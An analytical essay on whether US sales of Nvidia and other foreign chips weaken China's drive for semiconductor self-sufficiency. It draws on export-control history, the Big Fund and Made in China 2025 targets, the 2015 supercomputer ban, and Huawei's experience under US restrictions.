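# Whether foreign chip sales affect China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency

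## What is in dispute, and how an effect would show

China wants semiconductor self-sufficiency, which means being able to design and manufacture the chips it needs without suppliers that a foreign government can cut off. The current argument is mostly about AI chips, the processors used in data centres to build and run AI models. The best come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips China may buy, and since 2025 people in Washington have argued over whether to relax the restrictions for older Nvidia chips. They disagree partly about whether China will try less hard to make its own chips, or take longer to succeed, if its companies can buy good foreign ones. Evidence about how hard China is trying is often poor evidence about how well it is succeeding, and vice versa.

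One camp holds that China's drive for self-sufficiency is state policy and will continue whatever Nvidia sells. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, so American chips would add to the supply and do little to slow the domestic programme. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, points out that the programme is much older than the American restrictions. He also writes that Beijing has signalled it will make customers keep using products from Huawei, the Chinese company behind the Ascend AI chips, and let foreign chips fill the gaps.

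The other camp holds that good foreign chips take orders, users and urgency away from Chinese makers. According to WGBH's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (2025), Trump administration officials have argued that access to good but not cutting-edge chips would keep China dependent on American technology and weaken its drive for independence. Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* presents the case from the buyers' side. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are private companies that want the best tools they can get. If Nvidia's chips are unavailable, they all use local ones and none falls behind the others. Once Nvidia's chips are on sale, a company that keeps using local chips risks falling behind a rival that buys Nvidia's.

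Much of the American opposition to the sales comes from a separate worry that more computing power would help China's AI companies. That could be true whether or not the sales affect China's drive for self-sufficiency in chipmaking.

### The chips and the stages of supply

An AI chip performs a very large number of calculations at once. Developers use it for training (building a model from data) and inference (running the finished model for users). Processing power usually limits training, while inference more often depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data from its memory.

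Hopper is the generation of chips that Nvidia launched in 2022 with the H100. The H200, which reached customers in 2024, combines the same processor with more and faster memory. The H20 is a version that Nvidia weakened for China to meet American export limits. Nvidia has since released newer generations, but in late 2025 Hopper chips were still ahead of anything made in China. IFP calculated that the H200 had about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip of the time, and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. The argument that selling Hopper chips would hold back Huawei depends on that gap, since few buyers would choose a foreign chip that was no better than the local one.

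China's position varies considerably across the stages of chip supply. It is strongest in design, where Huawei, Alibaba, Cambricon and others have their own AI chips. But design still depends on foreign software, on which the United States imposed controls in 2025 and lifted them within a month (Taipei Times, 2025).

Most Chinese chip companies own no factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea or SMIC on the mainland. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 经济观察报 (Economic Observer), describes how this leaves them exposed to US export rules. Foreign foundries could make a mainland company's commercial chip without a licence if the foundry or an approved packaging firm certified that it had no more than 30 billion transistors. A US rule of November 2026 ended that permission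 for designs at 16 nanometres and below, a class of manufacturing that phones and cars rely on and that has been in commercial use for more than a decade. On the day the rule took effect, shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20 percent.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Huawei has relied mainly on a stockpile from Samsung and, to a lesser extent, SK Hynix, both South Korean companies, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. The same article put China's likely 2026 output at about 7 million HBM dies, enough for some 600,000 chips in the H100's class. That estimate now looks high. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, had begun producing an advanced type of memory in small quantities. No Chinese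 maker was producing HBM in volume as of 25 November, according to Downing (2026), *China's memory giants have a record year*.

Foundries and memory plants both need chipmaking tools, the machines that print, etch and deposit the layers of a chip. ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Many less advanced machines remain on sale, and CXMT uses American and Japanese equipment in its production.

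Any effect depends on what is being sold. A finished Nvidia chip competes with Chinese designers, foundries and memory makers. A foreign etching machine competes with Chinese toolmakers but helps a Chinese foundry make more chips, so selling it can bring self-sufficiency in chips closer while delaying self-sufficiency in chipmaking tools.

### What American export controls restrict

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the American tightening on semiconductors to 2018. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rules at the centre of the present dispute on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*.

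The rules introduced a licence requirement for sending China certain advanced AI chips and computers containing them, including some products made outside the United States. They also required a licence for equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which the bureau defined as processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM (a computer's working memory) at 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage chips with 128 layers or more. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories of this kind faced a "presumption of denial".

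Washington has since tightened the rules several times and sometimes loosened them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review, but the rule of November 2026 restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and that China is pushing harder for self-reliance.

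### How sales could weaken the drive

The revenue effect is the simplest. Imports take orders from domestic makers, which leaves them less money for research and factories. TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* covered an interview in which David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when it cleared the H200, said that selling China "lagging" chips was meant to "take market share away from Huawei".

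For this to work, the imported chip has to replace a domestic one, so that the Chinese maker loses a sale. If the maker sells its chip anyway, the import only adds to the supply. In August 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang 2026) described a market in which Huawei had sold all its 910Cs and buyers still could not fill the gap left by missing H200s. Huawei loses no order this year when an H200 is sold into that market. It might still lose some revenue, because buyers with an alternative can hold out for a lower price or put off next year's order, but the loss is much smaller than if every imported chip replaced a domestic one.

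The learning effect depends on who uses Huawei's chips. Most AI code runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which the company has refined over nearly two decades. Just Security describes the result as path dependence, in which a company that has built its skills and products around Nvidia's system tends to buy Nvidia again. Huawei's rival software is younger and, by IFP's account, prone to faults that are hard to fix. Huawei needs demanding users to find those faults and help remove them. It could sell every chip it makes and still learn little if the strongest engineering teams work on Nvidia's chips and everyone else uses its Ascends. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from a German research institute on China, describes something like that division. Beijing let a few leading AI companies order H200s while smaller firms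 with lighter needs moved towards domestic suppliers.

The urgency effect is that officials and company managers stop treating self-supply as pressing when they can depend on foreign chips. The best evidence for it comes from what happened when supply became less certain. For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, and they mostly resisted because foreign ones performed better, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Export controls gave buyers their own reason to switch, because they might lose access to foreign chips altogether. If that risk changed their minds, dependable supply should bring back some of their reluctance.

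### Why sales might change little, or backfire

State funding can replace lost revenue and so keep a Chinese chipmaker in business even if it loses many customers. CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion in public money for China's chip programme since 2014. In December 2025, four days after President Trump said he would allow H200 sales, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was weighing a further package of up to $70 billion.

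Purchase mandates protect Chinese chipmakers' orders from foreign competition. In 2024 China's industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and operators following that instruction will buy Chinese chips whatever Nvidia offers. Mandates do less for learning, because officials can more easily make a company buy a chip than use it well. AI Frontiers mentions media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may sit unused, and suggests that some state-owned firms bought them for political reasons, though it calls the evidence for this weak.

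Fear of a later cut-off is harder to offset, because a new sale does not remove it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Beijing knows it cannot rely on American technology that "could be limited at any time". The memory maker YMTC acted on this fear as early as 2019, when it and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American equipment from its production. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that no significant US control applied to the company at that point.

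*Back to the Future*, a July 2025 paper by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes how permission to buy foreign chips could even strengthen the drive for self-sufficiency. It considers a "sliding scale" under which Washington allows better chips into China as Chinese ones improve. Beijing would then have a second reason to support its own chipmakers, because each advance they made would oblige Washington to allow the sale of something better. Rhodium thinks keeping China dependent was arguably workable before October 2022, but that export controls have since taught Chinese companies to hedge. If so, foreign sales may make Chinese companies complacent when supply has never been interrupted, but not when it has been cut off and then restored.

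### What to look at in each case

Four things should move if sales weaken the drive, and they move at different speeds.

A loss of urgency among officials would show in state funding, as smaller funds, delayed programmes or easier terms for importers. Announced sums are easier to find than figures for actual spending, and a fund agreed before a change in supply is not evidence of how officials reacted to it.

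Factory capacity is a stronger sign, because a company that builds a production line commits its own future to it. But capacity changes slowly, so a plant that opens this year reflects decisions made several years ago. A plant that never opens may have lacked foreign tools rather than willing owners.

Orders for domestic chips respond fastest to changes in foreign sales and bear directly on the revenue effect. Measuring that effect requires knowing how many chips were sold, whether customers could choose between domestic and imported chips, and whether the maker had unsold stock or a waiting list, since in the short run only a maker with chips to spare can lose a sale to an import.

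The learning effect would show in whether capable developers write and tune their models for Ascend and other Chinese chips, or only for CUDA. Sales figures may not reflect this at all.

### The counterfactual problem

None of these measures can show what would have happened under a different policy. Suppose Chinese companies deliver 100,000 AI chips in the year before an import ban and 200,000 in the year after. This increase would not show that the ban raised deliveries if they had also doubled in each of the two years before it, because they might well have doubled again without a ban.

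CSIS found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the American controls began. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traced the science behind Chinese patents in many fields from 2000 to 2025 and found a sharp, broad rise in reliance on Chinese research. Given these trends, some progress in chips was likely regardless of American policy.

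Rising demand also makes any effect of foreign chip sales harder to isolate. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang 2026), a November 2026 article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, credited both surging demand for computing power and tighter American controls with speeding up self-sufficiency. One of its examples was CXMT, whose quarterly revenue had grown to seven times the figure of a year earlier. CXMT's president attributed the increase to new capacity and to higher prices during a memory shortage. Five days earlier, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma 2026), in the same newspaper, cited industry observers who called the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether the United States tightened its controls or relaxed them.

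The October 2022 controls make the effect of chip sales harder to isolate because they restricted both chips and chipmaking tools. Restricting Nvidia's chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while restricting tools makes it harder to serve them. Output after 2022 reflects both, so a modest figure could be the result of two large, opposing effects. AI Frontiers argues that with EUV machines, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, far above its actual position. CSIS's study of localization concludes that the controls clearly accelerated the drive for self-reliance. Both claims can be true if the controls made China try harder but reduced what it achieved. The best evidence on chip sales therefore comes from cases where the supply of finished chips changed but access to tools did not.

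## China's chip programme while foreign chips were freely sold, 2014–2018

Before 2018, Chinese phone makers and internet companies could buy almost any commercial chip. The Chinese government still used those years to set up what VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, calls its most ambitious and best-funded chip plans to date.

VerWey, then on the staff of the US International Trade Commission, traces the ambition to 1956, when a state science plan made semiconductors a priority. By 1985 state factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines, but only one factory met its targets. In the 1990s the government gave Huajing 2 billion yuan and found it an American partner, but the project took eight years and its chips were out of date when they reached the market. Huahong, which the government favoured later, started production on time with help from the Japanese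 company NEC. NEC staffed the plant mainly with Japanese engineers, so Chinese engineers learned little, and when memory prices fell Huahong lost 700 million yuan in a year. Chinese factories did not catch up in the 1980s and 1990s, although foreign companies were willing to sell equipment and share some know-how throughout that period.

### The 2014 guidelines and the Big Fund

The State Council, China's cabinet, published new guidelines for the chip industry in June 2014. They set up a high-level leading group and a special investment fund, according to China Daily's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014). According to the translation in The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025), the guidelines called for mass production at 32 and 28 nanometres by 2015 and at the more advanced 16 and 14 nanometres by 2020, with industry sales growing by more than 20 percent a year between those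 years. The main parts of the industry were to match the world's best by 2030.

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund is usually called the Big Fund. In July 2014 DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology publication, reported that Beijing planned to put 120 billion yuan ($19.3 billion) into it. VerWey cites an industry estimate that it had secured about $21 billion by 2017. He also gives a goal of $150 billion for national and provincial funds together. Provinces and cities had raised more than $80 billion by 2017. The Ministry of Finance was the Big Fund's largest shareholder, with 37 percent, followed by the China Development Bank's investment arm and the state tobacco company, which held 11 percent.

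These are large sums for a government to spend on one industry, but chip factories are very expensive. VerWey puts the cost of a new TSMC plant in Taiwan at $16 billion. The Big Fund could have paid for one such plant and had about $5 billion left for design, memory, packaging and tools.

Much of the plan also depended on foreign companies. The fund was supposed to buy chip companies abroad and attract others into joint ventures in China. Officials wanted to end China's dependence on foreign technology by acquiring as much of it as they could while it was for sale.

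### The self-supply targets

In May 2015 the State Council (2015) issued Made in China 2025, a ten-year manufacturing plan that described China's core technologies and high-end equipment as "highly dependent on foreign countries". Most accounts say the plan set two chip targets, with China supplying 40 percent of its own chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. According to Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, however, the plan's 70 percent goal covers "core basic components and key basic materials" for manufacturing, a much wider category than chips. Chai, in *China looks at 70% IC self-sufficiency in 2025*, reported both chip targets as China's aims within months of the plan's release, and Chen (2020), in *Self-sufficiency rate of China's chip industry to reach 70%*, repeated the 70 percent target on a Chinese government news site.

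A state advisory committee published targets specific to chips in a technical roadmap that autumn. Under the roadmap, translated by CSET as *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), local output was to meet 41 percent of Chinese demand in 2015, 49 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030. There were also goals for particular products. Chinese phone chips, for example, were to have 40 percent of the domestic market by 2025. *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap* (Kim and VerWey, 2019) describes the goals as non-binding and shows that a 2017 revision raised the targets to 58 percent for 2020 and 80 percent for 2030.

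The results look very poor beside these numbers. IC Insights, an American market research firm, estimated that factories in China made 15.9 percent of the chips the country used in 2020, by value, up from 10.2 percent in 2010. EMSNow's *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its “Made in China 2025”*, which published the estimate, reports that nearly two thirds of this output came from plants owned by foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and TSMC. Chinese-owned companies supplied only 5.9 percent of the market, down from the 6.1 percent that Ye's *China to fall short of Made in China 2025 localisation target* reported for the year before.

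| Share of China's chip demand met at home | Earlier figure | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 roadmap | 41% (2015) | 49% | – | 75% |
| 2017 roadmap | 33% (2016) | 58% | – | 80% |
| Targets as usually quoted | – | 40% | 70% | – |
| IC Insights: all factories in China | 15.3% (2018) | 15.9% | 19.4% (2021 forecast) | – |
| IC Insights: Chinese-owned companies only | 6.1% (2019) | 5.9% | – | – |

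The roadmap and IC Insights must have measured different things, so the difference between 49 and 15.9 percent is not the shortfall. The roadmap started from 41 percent in 2015, but three years later IC Insights found only about 15 percent. Kim and VerWey think the official figures probably came from China's own industry association. They also point out that the 2017 roadmap treated every chip made in China as one used in China, and did not distinguish Chinese manufacturers from foreign ones. The change over time is a fairer comparison. The 2017 roadmap called for a gain of 25 percentage points in four years, while the share measured by IC Insights rose by less than six points in ten years.

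China's low share of production also does not reflect some of its progress in design, because IC Insights counted chips by where they were made. A chip designed in Shenzhen and manufactured by TSMC in Taiwan counted as an import. Chai expected Chinese chip designers' sales to grow by 21 percent in 2015, to $19.5 billion. These companies were growing quickly in a market open to foreign competitors, partly because they could use foreign foundries.

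A higher self-sufficiency percentage would not necessarily have protected China from a cut-off. A foreign-owned plant in Wuxi or Dalian reduces imports, but its owner still answers to a foreign government. Rhodium Group found that the roadmap used "self-sufficiency" in several senses, from goods made in China by any company to goods whose parts were also under Chinese control. According to Evertiq's *Without technology, China's 'MIC 2025' to fall short of its goals*, IC Insights objected to setting any percentage target because one missing chip, even a cheap one, can be enough to undo self-sufficiency.

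### The 2015 supercomputer ban

The United States did restrict sales to one small group of buyers in this period. In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to send its Xeon and Xeon Phi chips to certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied and the department refused, according to a company statement in The Register (2015). In February 2015 the department put four institutions on a list of restricted buyers: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reported that American officials suspected China was using the institutions' supercomputers in nuclear tests. The Guangzhou centre's supercomputer, Tianhe-2, ran on Intel chips and was then the fastest in the world.

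Sixteen months later another Chinese machine took first place. The Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, reached 93 petaflops (93 quadrillion calculations a second) on the standard test, almost three times Tianhe-2's result, and all of its 40,960 processors were Chinese. Given the dates, the ban cannot account for most of this achievement.

Slides by Fu (2017), *Sunway TaihuLight*, trace the Sunway line to a 1998 machine that used commercial chips. The second machine, the BlueLight of 2011, used a Chinese 16-core processor. That processor was the third generation of its design, and Clarke's *Chinese processors power supercomputer* reported that the processor line was thought to have been developed mainly for military use. The TaihuLight's 260-core chip succeeded the BlueLight's processor.

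TaihuLight's builders wrote in *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016), submitted in May 2016, that programmers had started work on a pilot system "around a year ago". The pilot was therefore working by about May 2015, three months after the ban and nine months after Washington first contacted Intel. Nine months is too short to design and manufacture a processor as large as TaihuLight's and build a pilot machine around it, so the design was almost certainly well advanced before either event. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, likewise concluded that the ban probably made no difference to TaihuLight's timetable, though he thought it led to a more concerted effort on Chinese processors afterwards.

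The Wuxi centre was not among the four institutions on the 2015 list. The United States added it in April 2021, together with Sunway's chip designers, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021). So when the state-funded centre chose a Chinese chip for the TaihuLight, Washington had not yet singled it out. The centre also did not need the chip to be good at everything, whereas a commercial customer might well have gone elsewhere. The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China’s Chart-Topping New Supercomputer* described the machine's memory as very slow. On a second test, which depends more on moving data, the TaihuLight reached only 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak, compared with about 2 percent for other leading machines.

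The ban mainly affected Tianhe-2. NUDT had planned to upgrade it in 2015 to more than 110 petaflops with Intel's newest accelerators, and was also planning its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. When the Intel parts became unavailable, NUDT sped up development of the Matrix-2000 and used it instead, according to WikiChip's *Matrix-2000*. The upgraded machine had a peak of 95 petaflops, at least 14 percent below the original plan. The upgrade was also late, with only a quarter of the work complete in September 2017, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017).

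This is a clear example of displacement, though a very small one. A military university was preparing a domestic chip but still intended to buy from Intel, and it used the Chinese chip only when it had no choice. If a buyer with such strong reasons to avoid American parts preferred them while they were on sale, private companies with less at stake presumably did so too. Losing access delayed the project by about two years and reduced its performance somewhat, but it gave a Chinese design team an order it would otherwise have lost. However, the team had designed the Matrix-2000 for one computer, so the order did not bring it the range of customers that a commercial chipmaker learns from.

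Chinese supercomputing has continued on domestic processors. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, June 2026) gives a result of 2,198 petaflops for a new machine in Shenzhen built on Chinese processors, compared with 1,809 for El Capitan in the United States. Supercomputing suits a policy of using domestic processors unusually well, because the state is the customer, buys only a few machines and can pay for the chip as part of the project. The TaihuLight, for example, cost about $270 million, including research and development. A phone maker that ships tens of millions of handsets, by contrast, has to care about the price and quality of every chip.

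### Did the drive need a ban?

China issued the guidelines, created the Big Fund and set the Made in China 2025 targets when foreign chips were easy to buy, so its chip programme plainly did not need a shortage to begin. The newsletter Culpium sets out the case for selling Nvidia chips to China, then rejects it partly on this ground. It argues that a lack of foreign chips never spurred Chinese semiconductor development, because the course "was set long before China even knew who Nvidia was".

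The documents support him on officials' motives. The roadmap lists national security and greater self-sufficiency among the greatest needs driving the chip industry. Officials thus saw dependence itself as the problem, and buying more foreign chips increases it. This is nearly the reverse of the urgency effect. Officials raised their targets in 2017 as imports grew, whereas the targets should have slipped if open supply had made Beijing complacent.

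China was already planning to expand its chip funding before Washington cut off Huawei in 2019. The 2015 roadmap had recommended second and third phases of the Big Fund, and VerWey cites reports from May 2018 of talks about a second fund of $47 billion. Beijing raised the second fund in 2019, at about $32 billion. The later funds are therefore weaker evidence that the controls drove the expansion than their timing suggests. The controls may have made it larger or faster, but evidence from 2014 to 2018 cannot show by how much. Culpium's "never" is therefore too strong, because an old policy can still become more urgent. NUDT, for example, sped up a chip it was already planning.

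### Did open supply cause the shortfall?

Companies resisted official pressure to buy Chinese chips, according to CSIS. CDRinfo's *China's Plan to Achieve Chip Self-Sufficiency* reports that Chinese chip imports rose by almost 20 percent in 2018, to $312 billion, four years after the State Council's guidelines. (The customs figure is about twice IC Insights' estimate of the whole Chinese chip market, so the two evidently measure different things.) Private buyers could have given some of these import orders to Chinese makers but mostly did not, as the revenue effect predicts.

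But for many products, China had no comparable domestic chip for foreign sales to displace. VerWey put Chinese chipmakers at least two generations behind their foreign competitors in consumer electronics chips. Kim and VerWey put Chinese makers of graphics processors, the chips Nvidia built its AI business on, five to ten years behind. If Nvidia had stopped selling to China in 2016, Chinese AI companies would have had fewer chips. Chinese chipmakers could have sought Nvidia's customers, but would have had no comparable product to sell them for years.

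Many of the buyers were foreign companies. Factories in China assembled most of the world's smartphones, many of them for foreign brands and for export. Kim and VerWey cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that foreign multinationals accounted for most of China's chip consumption. They calculate that chips in goods for use within China made up about 20 percent of the world market, whereas in official figures China's share was more than half. An American company that had its phones assembled in Zhengzhou chose the chips at home, and a purchase mandate from Beijing would not easily have changed that. These imports took little business from Chinese chipmakers, but they made the targets much harder to meet.

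Rhodium Group blames Chinese policy for "profound waste", as local governments paid for duplicate and inefficient projects. VerWey cites earlier research on Chinese industrial planning that found systemic corruption, capital misdirected to state-owned companies and poor coordination between Beijing and the provinces. In a second 2019 paper with the same title, VerWey predicted that China's plans at the time would fall short because of a lack of skilled people and intense international competition. That competition was partly a result of the open market. Established foreign companies had better chips and larger sales over which to spread their costs, and as long as they could sell in China, newcomers had to compete with them from the start.

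Waste and corruption alone do not explain much of the chip programme's poor results, because high-speed rail succeeded under the same government with many of the same faults. Between 2004 and 2006 China invited Siemens, Kawasaki, Alstom and Bombardier to bid for rail contracts on condition that they worked with Chinese manufacturers. By 2009 domestic companies held about 85 percent of the market, according to Rhodium Group. Foreign companies could sell in both industries, but the state controlled rail orders and could require technology transfer as a condition of sale. Chip buyers were private companies that wanted the best available parts quickly. Chip technology was also advancing faster, so Chinese factories could reach the previous year's standard and still be behind.

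Technical difficulty and lack of experience therefore seem the best explanation for most of the shortfall. Foreign competition made it worse, most clearly where a usable Chinese product was nearly ready, as at NUDT. This period is also a limited guide to AI chips today, because Chinese companies that bought from Nvidia in 2016 rarely had a serious Chinese alternative. Huawei and others have since produced AI chips that large customers will buy, so imports can now displace more domestic sales than they could then, provided the Chinese makers can manufacture enough chips to fill the orders.

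## Huawei: cut off from its suppliers, then allowed to buy older chips

The buyers that lost access to Intel chips in 2015 were state institutions with a handful of supercomputers. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a large commercial maker of telecoms equipment and phones. ZTE had admitted 380 violations of American export rules in a 2017 settlement. It then made false statements about how it had disciplined 39 employees involved in the violations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). The penalty barred ZTE from buying American parts for seven years, which threatened its survival, according to Caixin's *The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry* (2018).

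The ban lasted only 88 days. To regain access to its suppliers, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accepted ten years' probation, during which the Commerce Department can cut it off again if it breaks the terms.

On a visit to Wuhan within two weeks of the ban, President Xi Jinping recalled that China had built nuclear weapons and a satellite under a Western embargo, and said the country should "discard our disillusions and rely on ourselves", according to Caixin's *China Vows to Make Its Own Optoelectronic Microchips* (2018). A month later he told Chinese scientists that core technologies are not always for sale when a country needs them, in a speech the Communist Party published as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (2021). But he had held this view since at least March 2013, when he said in a speech quoted by Strider, an intelligence company,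 that core technologies "cannot be bought with money".

The ban probably changed more minds in business. Caixin reported that the internet company Alibaba and the household appliance maker Gree had pledged to invest billions of yuan in chips. The Big Fund was also raising money then, but officials had already been planning that round, so the private pledges are better evidence of a change.

Some Chinese chip executives worried more about foreign sales than foreign bans. In 2017 the American company Qualcomm, a leading supplier of phone processors, announced a joint venture with state-owned Datang to sell cheap phone chips. Zhao Weiguo, the president of the chip company Tsinghua Unigroup, was among those who feared that Qualcomm's scale and low costs would hurt domestic makers. Their concern was the revenue effect, and their objections delayed approval for a year. Beijing approved the venture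 in May 2018, during the ZTE ban.

### From the 2019 listing to the 2023 phone

Huawei was a harder target than ZTE because it designed many of its own chips. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the Kirin processors in its best phones, and TSMC manufactured them. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. Huawei then had 92 core suppliers, 33 of them American, according to KrASIA's *Huawei says it has backup plan*.

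HiSilicon's head, He Tingbo, responded with a letter to staff that described years of preparation for losing access to American chips, according to Sixth Tone, an online magazine in Shanghai. Huawei told reporters that it had been stockpiling chips since before the ZTE ban, though analysts quoted by Fortune (2019) thought it had only three months' supply. TechNode's *China Voices Huawei veteran spare tire talk is whistling in the dark* (2019) summarises an article by an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former senior researcher at Huawei and disputed that the company had real substitutes ready. Huawei had good reason to sound prepared that week, so the letter is weak evidence of how much it had done. But HiSilicon was already designing processors for Huawei's flagship phones when the company could still buy freely from Qualcomm. Hubble, an investment company that Huawei had set up a month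 before the listing, went on to buy stakes in dozens of Chinese chip suppliers.

The listing left TSMC, HiSilicon's most important supplier, largely unaffected because most chips made in Taiwan fell outside the American rules. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended its controls to certain goods made abroad for Huawei. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer, and had 120 days to deliver existing ones, according to Fortune's *Huawei says “survival” is primary focus as U.S. expands restrictions* (2020). Huawei might still have bought standard chips from other designers, but in August the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) prevented this by covering foreign-made items that would go into any part or equipment Huawei made, bought or ordered.

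TSMC stopped shipping chips to Huawei in mid-September 2020. The last Kirin chip it made for Huawei's flagship phones was the 5-nanometre Kirin 9000, and Huawei's consumer chief had warned that the line might end there, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*.

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a new Kirin processor that SMIC made on a 7-nanometre process. Huawei had taken almost three years to return to selling such phones, and the manufacturing process was less advanced than the one it had used in 2020.

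SMIC gained a great deal when Huawei lost access to TSMC. Until then, Huawei had given TSMC its most demanding work, and SMIC could not learn from it. Once Washington cut off that access, one of the best chip design teams in China had to make SMIC's factory work. This is strong evidence for both the revenue effect and the learning effect in manufacturing. SMIC's gains depended on its having the necessary machines, many of them foreign.

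### The licences for Qualcomm and Intel

During those three years Huawei could still buy some American processors. The August 2020 rules let officials consider licences case by case for items below the 5G level, according to the law firm Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology Abroad* (2020). On 13 November Qualcomm received a licence for "a number of products, which includes some 4G products", a spokeswoman told Reuters (ABS-CBN News, *Qualcomm receives US permission to sell 4G chips to Huawei*). Intel and AMD already had permits, according to Yicai Global's *Qualcomm Gets US Permit to Sell 4G Chips to Huawei, Source Says* (2020).

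According to Engadget's *Qualcomm gets US permission to sell 4G phone chips to Huawei*, Qualcomm had reportedly argued that if it could not sell to Huawei, rivals outside the United States would. Nvidia's supporters now make a similar argument, with Huawei as the rival. Qualcomm's argument was weaker in 2020 than it sounds, because the August rule also applied to those rivals. Yicai Global lists nearly ten suppliers that had applied for US licences to supply Huawei, including the Taiwanese designer MediaTek and even a Chinese foundry, SMIC.

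Huawei built its main phones around the chips Qualcomm was licensed to sell it, though many had expected the licence to matter little. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, had predicted a "limited impact" because customers were moving to 5G phones, according to NDTV (2020). Before the restrictions, Huawei had used its own chips in its flagships and Qualcomm's in cheaper models, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm gets US govt licence to supply Huawei with 4G chips* (2020). The P50 of 2021 and the Mate 50 of 2022 instead ran on versions of Qualcomm's top processors without 5G. These chips were "older" only in their radio and otherwise about as good as anything Huawei's competitors could buy, so they resemble the weakened H20 more than the H200.

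Qualcomm (2024) reported about $560 million of product revenue from Huawei between late September 2023 and 7 May 2024, when the Commerce Department revoked its licence with immediate effect. That is roughly $900 million a year, excluding the patent royalties Huawei continued to pay. That annual figure may overstate a normal year's sales, because press reports in 2023 had warned that Washington might revoke the licences, and Huawei could have been stockpiling.

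Intel lost its licence on the same day, according to the two companies' filings, reported in *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei* (Clarke, 2024). Intel then cut its revenue forecast for a single quarter by nearly $500 million, according to *Qualcomm doesn't expect any product revenue from Huawei beyond 2024* (Tom's Hardware, 2024). The cut gives some idea of the scale, but it is not a figure for Intel's sales to Huawei.

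### Did Huawei slow its own work while it could buy?

Access to Qualcomm's chips does not seem to have stopped Huawei from developing its own phone processors. The Mate 60 Pro came out 33 months after Qualcomm received its licence to sell to Huawei and about eight months before Qualcomm lost that licence. A new flagship processor usually takes at least two years to design and bring to production, and HiSilicon also had to adapt its designs to a foundry that had never made a chip this advanced for it. Most of that work must have taken place while Huawei was buying from Qualcomm.

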